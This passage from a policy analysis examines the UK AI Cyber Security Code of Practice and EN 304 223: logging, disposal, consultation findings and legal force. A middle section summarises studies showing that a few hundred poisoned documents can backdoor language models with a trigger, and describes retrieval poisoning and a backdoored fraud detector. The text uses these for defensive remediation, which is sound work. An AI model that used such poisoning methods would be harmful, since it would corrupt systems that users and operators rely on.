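The new duty is stronger but narrower. If the retailer's chatbot emailed a customer's order history to the dishonest seller, a log of actions would show the email but perhaps not the hidden line in the manual that caused it. Companies have good reason not to record everything, since people type private matters into chatbots. Sotiropoulos advises against keeping full prompts unless the company anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting, and suggests logging times and session numbers instead.

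The Code recommends, but does not require, that System Operators analyse their logs, so a company can comply without doing so. Monitoring a model's performance and internal workings is also only a recommendation. For a fraud detector, Sotiropoulos suggests tracking how much the model relies on each feature of a transaction. A sudden fall in the importance of location could mean that criminals have changed tactics or that someone has tampered with the model.

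### Principle 13: disposal

Discarded models and datasets can leak private information, and a poisoned dataset can damage the next model trained on it. Half of the 100 people who answered a question about whether any provisions were missing said yes, and a small number of them asked for rules on the end of a system's life. DSIT agreed to add them, partly to match the OECD's definition of the AI life cycle.

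The disposal provision needed clearer wording. A company that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model must involve Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". After a sale, this makes sense if it means the seller must delete its remaining copies. But if one hospital shares ownership of a model with another, both want to keep it, and the provision, read literally, requires the first to destroy it. Sotiropoulos treats secure transfer and deletion as alternatives, which is presumably what DSIT intended. In the Code's next sentence, which is also garbled, the stated aim is to "protect AI security issues". ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), the European Standard based on the Code, corrects that sentence but keeps the one on disposal.

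A company that retires a system must delete "applicable data and configuration details". It is unclear whether this includes model weights. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, but the Code lists models and data separately elsewhere, so a company could argue that it may keep the weights. Sotiropoulos includes weights in his fraud example. The Code does not mention copies held in backups or by customers, and nobody can retrieve every copy of a model that the public has already downloaded.

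### How little poison is enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger and gibberish.

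Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model. When they trained a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests could easily miss the backdoor.

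Gibberish is a fairly mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the further training that companies give a model before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with a far larger share of poisoned data, 0.1%, and found mixed results. After three further stages of training, one kind of poison still worked in 12.5% of attempts on a model with 4 billion parameters, but in only 1.3% on one with 600 million. By then, another kind had no effect on the smaller models tested.

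The attack in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) needed no trigger. Posts planted in public discussions, making up 0.1% of the training text, raised the rate at which a very small model preferred the attacker's favoured answer from 55% to 74%. Larger models kept less of the effect after training to follow instructions, from about 40% in the smallest model to less than 15% in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. An attacker may therefore need few documents to change a model's behaviour, but whether the change reaches the finished product depends on the attack and the later training.

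Attackers can also poison the documents a chatbot looks up before it answers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per targeted question. The Code's rule on recording sources covers only training data, though Sotiropoulos extends it to the documents a chatbot looks up.

### Poisoned data reported a year after training

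Sotiropoulos repeatedly uses the example of a software company that trains an open model further on other datasets and runs it as a fraud detector. The base model came from a public website and had no documentation. Suppose a year after training, a security researcher reports that someone planted false records in a public dataset of transactions. The records label payments as legitimate whenever the reference contains a certain code, so a criminal could add the code to get a fraudulent payment through. The experiments on language models do not show how many such records would corrupt a fraud detector, but the company has to assume that the attack may have worked.

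The company first checks its records. If it noted the time of each download, it can tell whether it collected the dataset before or after the attacker changed it. If it noted only the source, it can't rule out the attack. It has no records of the base model's training data, only a written justification under Principle 7 for accepting that risk. In Sotiropoulos's example, the company hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing, and they might remember what data was used.

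Next the company retests the model. Repeating the original accuracy tests would help little, because hardly any genuine payments contain the code. Now that testers know the code, they can add it to known frauds and see whether the model approves them. They can also search the logs for past payments that contained it. The Code of Practice does not specify how long to keep logs, and a company that deleted them after six months could not tell its clients how much fraud it had missed. One of Sotiropoulos's warning signs for this system is a 20% jump in fraud signals, which would not have revealed this backdoor because it makes the signals fall.

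To get a clean model, the company may have to remove the false records and train again, perhaps from a different base model, because after a year every backup may be poisoned. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but the company could not rely on that. In the meantime, an ordinary program can send every payment containing the code to a human reviewer, a contingency measure of the kind Principle 11 calls for. The retrained model is a major update, so the company should repeat its security tests and include the code this time. It must also tell its clients before it switches models, but it should not delay the switch to give them a month's notice.

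Sotiropoulos would have the company delete the transaction data and the old model's weights and configurations, and have the Data Custodian check the deletion. Under the Code's wording, the company could arguably leave the poisoned weights on a server, where a colleague might reuse them. Deleting everything immediately would also be wrong, because investigators may need the dataset and the old model as evidence.

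Some clients may have received copies of the model to run themselves. They can use the hashes to check whether their copy is the poisoned version. The company must notify these clients of the update, but the Code does not require it to make sure they delete the old file.

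## What force the Code has: voluntary rules, the European Standard and UK law

The Code is voluntary and no regulator enforces it, but existing laws still apply to AI systems. If a retailer's chatbot leaked a customer's order history, the data protection regulator could act against the retailer, because the law requires appropriate security for personal data whatever software a company uses. A company can bind itself to the Code by signing a contract that requires compliance, and it may break consumer law if it falsely advertises that it complies.

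### The alternatives DSIT considered

DSIT discussed seven other measures in Annex E of its consultation paper. It had seven criteria for judging them, including cost, measurability and consistency with other countries' policies, but it published only a short explanation for each measure, with no scores or cost estimates.

| Measure | DSIT's reasoning |
|---|---|
| More guidance for businesses | Left open; DSIT asked respondents whether they needed it |
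| Consulting on binding rules | The government needed more evidence and international agreement first |
| Certification scheme | Industry should lead it, once countries agree on the requirements |
| Security guide that developers complete for customers | Burden on developers, possible liability, no clear advantage over a code |
| More guidance for developers | The NCSC had already published guidelines, and risks arise at every stage |
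| Guidance for consumers | The burden should not fall on consumers first |
| Awareness campaign | A code would do more to change the market |

DSIT had good reason to hold back on binding rules. It could not tell from its evidence which measures reduce attacks, and a voluntary code is easier to correct than a law. Starting with a voluntary code had also led to legislation before. In 2018 the government published one for internet-connected consumer products such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. In April 2024 the UK made three of the code's 13 guidelines compulsory, on default passwords, reporting vulnerabilities and stating how long a product will receive updates. But that took five and a half years, and the rules that became law were narrow and easy to check, unlike much of the AI Code.

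The objection to a guide for customers is weaker. Many of the firms in DSIT's 2024 survey did not know what security to expect from AI suppliers, and a written statement from the supplier would have told them. Suppliers would risk liability mainly if a statement were false or careless, and because of that risk, buyers could have relied on it. DSIT later adopted a small part of the idea, since System Operators must now explain in writing why they use a poorly documented model.

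### What respondents wanted instead

Of the 98 respondents who answered Question 24, 64% agreed with this analysis, 20% disagreed and 15% did not know. DSIT reported comments from 28 respondents who had answered no, but 20% of 98 is only about 20. Some of the 28 agreed that regulation would burden smaller companies, so DSIT may have mistakenly included comments from respondents who agreed with the analysis.

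DSIT's response names no respondents and summarises their arguments as short themes. DSIT calls a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of those answering a question raised it. Binding rules were a frequently cited theme among opponents of the two-part plan and in the comments on Annex E.

The case for binding rules is that customers can rarely tell whether a model is secure. A supplier that spends on security may therefore lose business to a cheaper one that does not, and the firms that care least about security have the least reason to adopt a voluntary code. DSIT replied that 80% of respondents supported its plan. This is a poor answer, because anyone who wanted a code first and a law later could have said yes to Question 7, and DSIT recorded comments in favour of making the requirements compulsory at some point. Its argument about international agreement is better, since many suppliers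 sell the same model in dozens of countries.

Other opponents of the plan thought another standard was unnecessary. Garraghan's finding that the main frameworks overlap gives them some support. A company that already follows one framework would have to spend time comparing it with the Code, perhaps without becoming any more secure. DSIT answered that the Code brings together requirements from many existing frameworks and that early adopters would already meet at least part of the ETSI standard. Early adoption saves work only if customers ask for the ETSI standard rather than a rival one.

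DSIT put question 23, on costs, only to organisations. Of the 65 that answered, 62% expected financial or other effects, 15% expected none and 23% did not know. DSIT also asked for data, but very few supplied any. It accepted that the Code would cost money, but believed that the impact of a successful attack outweighed the cost.

That comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the Code would reduce the risk. Suppose compliance costs a company £20,000 a year and a successful attack would cost it £500,000. Compliance pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least four percentage points. DSIT had no figures for the cost or the reduction. Losses to customers and other outsiders would justify more spending, but a company deciding for itself has less reason to count them, which is another argument for binding rules.

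About half of the 101 people who answered Question 25 wanted measures that were not on DSIT's list. Investment in skills was the only one cited often, since a company cannot follow rules that its staff do not understand. DSIT pointed to its existing training programmes, the new Implementation Guide and a study of the UK market that found a significant number of firms selling services that match the Code. Companies can buy this help, although small ones may not be able to afford it.

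A smaller group asked for certification, which would let buyers without expertise compare suppliers. DSIT left this to industry, though it continued to discuss the standard with certification firms. Others wanted the government to use its own purchasing to improve security. This seems the most practical proposal, because a department can put security conditions in its contracts without a new law, and suppliers that change a product for the government may sell the safer version to everyone. DSIT replied only that it was working with procurement colleagues to keep policies aligned.

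DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reported that more than 140 firms had signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a scheme separate from the Code that the government formally launched in July 2026. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join an early warning service and require Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, across their supply chains. None of these promises is specific to AI.

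The remaining questions produced less disagreement. Just over half of the 96 respondents to Question 26 named other forums that DSIT should work with, and DSIT promised to follow the work of other standards bodies. In Question 27, 46% of 99 respondents raised further risks, and several sent examples of attacks that had exploited weaknesses in particular AI systems. DSIT called the examples very helpful but did not describe them, although real attacks were the main gap in its published research. Respondents to Question 28 often asked for a permanent way to consult industry, which DSIT said it would explore.

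### How the Code became a European Standard

DSIT had planned to send the revised Code to ETSI in September 2024 but did not publish it until January 2025. ETSI published the text that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, a type of document that one of its committees can approve. The Implementation Guide became the basis of a separate technical report, TR 104 128, which gives examples and imposes no requirements.

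A European Standard needs wider approval, so on 8 September 2025 ETSI opened a three-month procedure in which national standards bodies consulted on the text and voted. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December.

ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions as the specification. Of these, 49 provisions contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations. The wording is almost the same as in the UK Code, including the weak points. Organisations must still "identify" access controls but have no explicit duty to adopt them, and the definition of affected entities still covers those "not directly affected" by AI.

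ETSI did not edit the text thoroughly. The definition of End-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", which makes little sense in a European Standard. The provision on protecting sensitive data refers readers to the clause on suppliers, but the relevant rules are in the clause on infrastructure. These mistakes do little harm, but they suggest that the vote changed the document's status more than its content.

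The main addition links the Code's roles to the EU AI Act. Developers can be "providers" under the Act when they put a system on the market or into service. System Operators can be "deployers", who have lighter duties, but can also become providers if they change the system. This is a useful warning for a company that adapts a bought model, though it is less precise than the Act. For high-risk systems, the Act generally requires a substantial modification before a deployer becomes a provider, so a minor change to a setting would not normally be enough.

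### What the standard obliges anyone to do

EN 304 223 creates duties for national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. Its main effect is that buyers and suppliers in different countries, such as the UK and France, can now refer to the same text in a contract.

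Some European Standards have more legal weight. Under the AI Act, if a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The presumption applies only if the European Commission has requested the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

EN 304 223, as ETSI published it, does not give this presumption. In 2023 the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. ETSI lists the Act only among references "not required for conformance", and the standard has no table matching its provisions to the Act's articles. A British firm might, for example, sell EU employers software for screening job applicants. The Act treats such software as high-risk and requires appropriate security, including protection against data poisoning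 where relevant. The firm could use the threat models, test results and records it kept under EN 304 223 as evidence, but it would still have to show how they satisfy each legal requirement.

Another ETSI document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing AI systems against the standard. Assessors need it because EN 304 223 sets requirements without tests. Anyone can check whether a company has published a vulnerability policy, but two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a system can "withstand" attacks or whether its protections are "proportionate". A shared method could make their judgements more consistent and provide a basis for a future certification scheme. But TS 104 216 is an optional reference, so a company can declare that it meets the standard without using this method.

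### The Code after DSIT

DSIT promised on the Code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), to update the Code and the Guide to mirror ETSI's versions. In May 2026, more than a year after ETSI published its specification, the page still listed no update since 31 January 2025. The delay makes little practical difference while the provisions match, although companies have to use two numbering systems. For example, provision 8.2 of the Code, on public training data, is 5.2.4-2 in the standard. If ETSI revises its text and the UK does not follow, companies will have to choose between two sets of rules.

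In July 2026 a new Prime Minister broke up DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out where its work would go. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. The cyber security team moved to the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), with its staff and funding. DSIT's cyber security directorate had run the consultation, so DCMS is presumably now responsible for the Code, while the Cabinet Office handles AI strategy.

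They also inherited a promise to monitor uptake of the Code, which DSIT had intended to help the government decide whether AI needs regulation. But DSIT launched the Code without a certificate or a register of adopters, either of which would have made counting easy. Cyber Essentials does issue certificates, 61,430 of them in the year to June 2026, so officials can follow its growth every quarter. Those certificates cover basic security and do not show whether a company checks its training data or limits a chatbot's permissions.

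The government could repeat the 2024 business survey, but with 239 AI users in each round, a change of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. That calculation assumes random samples, and the first survey's sample was not random. Even a clear rise in AI-specific security practices would not prove that the Code caused it, since firms might be reacting to news of attacks or to demands from insurers.

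### Binding law in 2025 and 2026

When DSIT published the Code in January 2025, it also promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". It wanted to put the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on a statutory footing too. The proposed law would have dealt with the risks of the most advanced models, so it would not have required a retailer to secure its chatbot.

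By October 2026 the commitment had become vaguer. In a speech as AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. The Code looks weak by that comparison, because it has no law behind it and no inspector.

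The measures he announced that day mostly concerned the government's own work and did not oblige companies to do anything. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described plans to extend the use of advanced AI in government cyber defence, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan's written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), added that the government would set up a specialist capability for major incidents of this kind.

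The government also said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The Bill updates the 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, to manage cyber risks. By September it had already completed its committee stage in the House of Lords.

On 19 October, a week after the speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In an UnHerd opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described much wider powers, with broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The two accounts are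 compatible, since investigators may need to examine a model to find out why it failed. But a power to inspect foreign developers would be a far greater change than a duty on British hospitals to report incidents.

The government plans to consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, the regulations that ministers make under an Act. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November 2026. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the Bill as progressing through Parliament.

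If ministers wanted to give the Code legal force, they could start with these regulations, which could refer to EN 304 223 when defining what an essential service must do to secure its AI. Ministers would probably have to choose a few provisions, as the government did with consumer devices, and rewrite the vague ones so that a regulator could check compliance.
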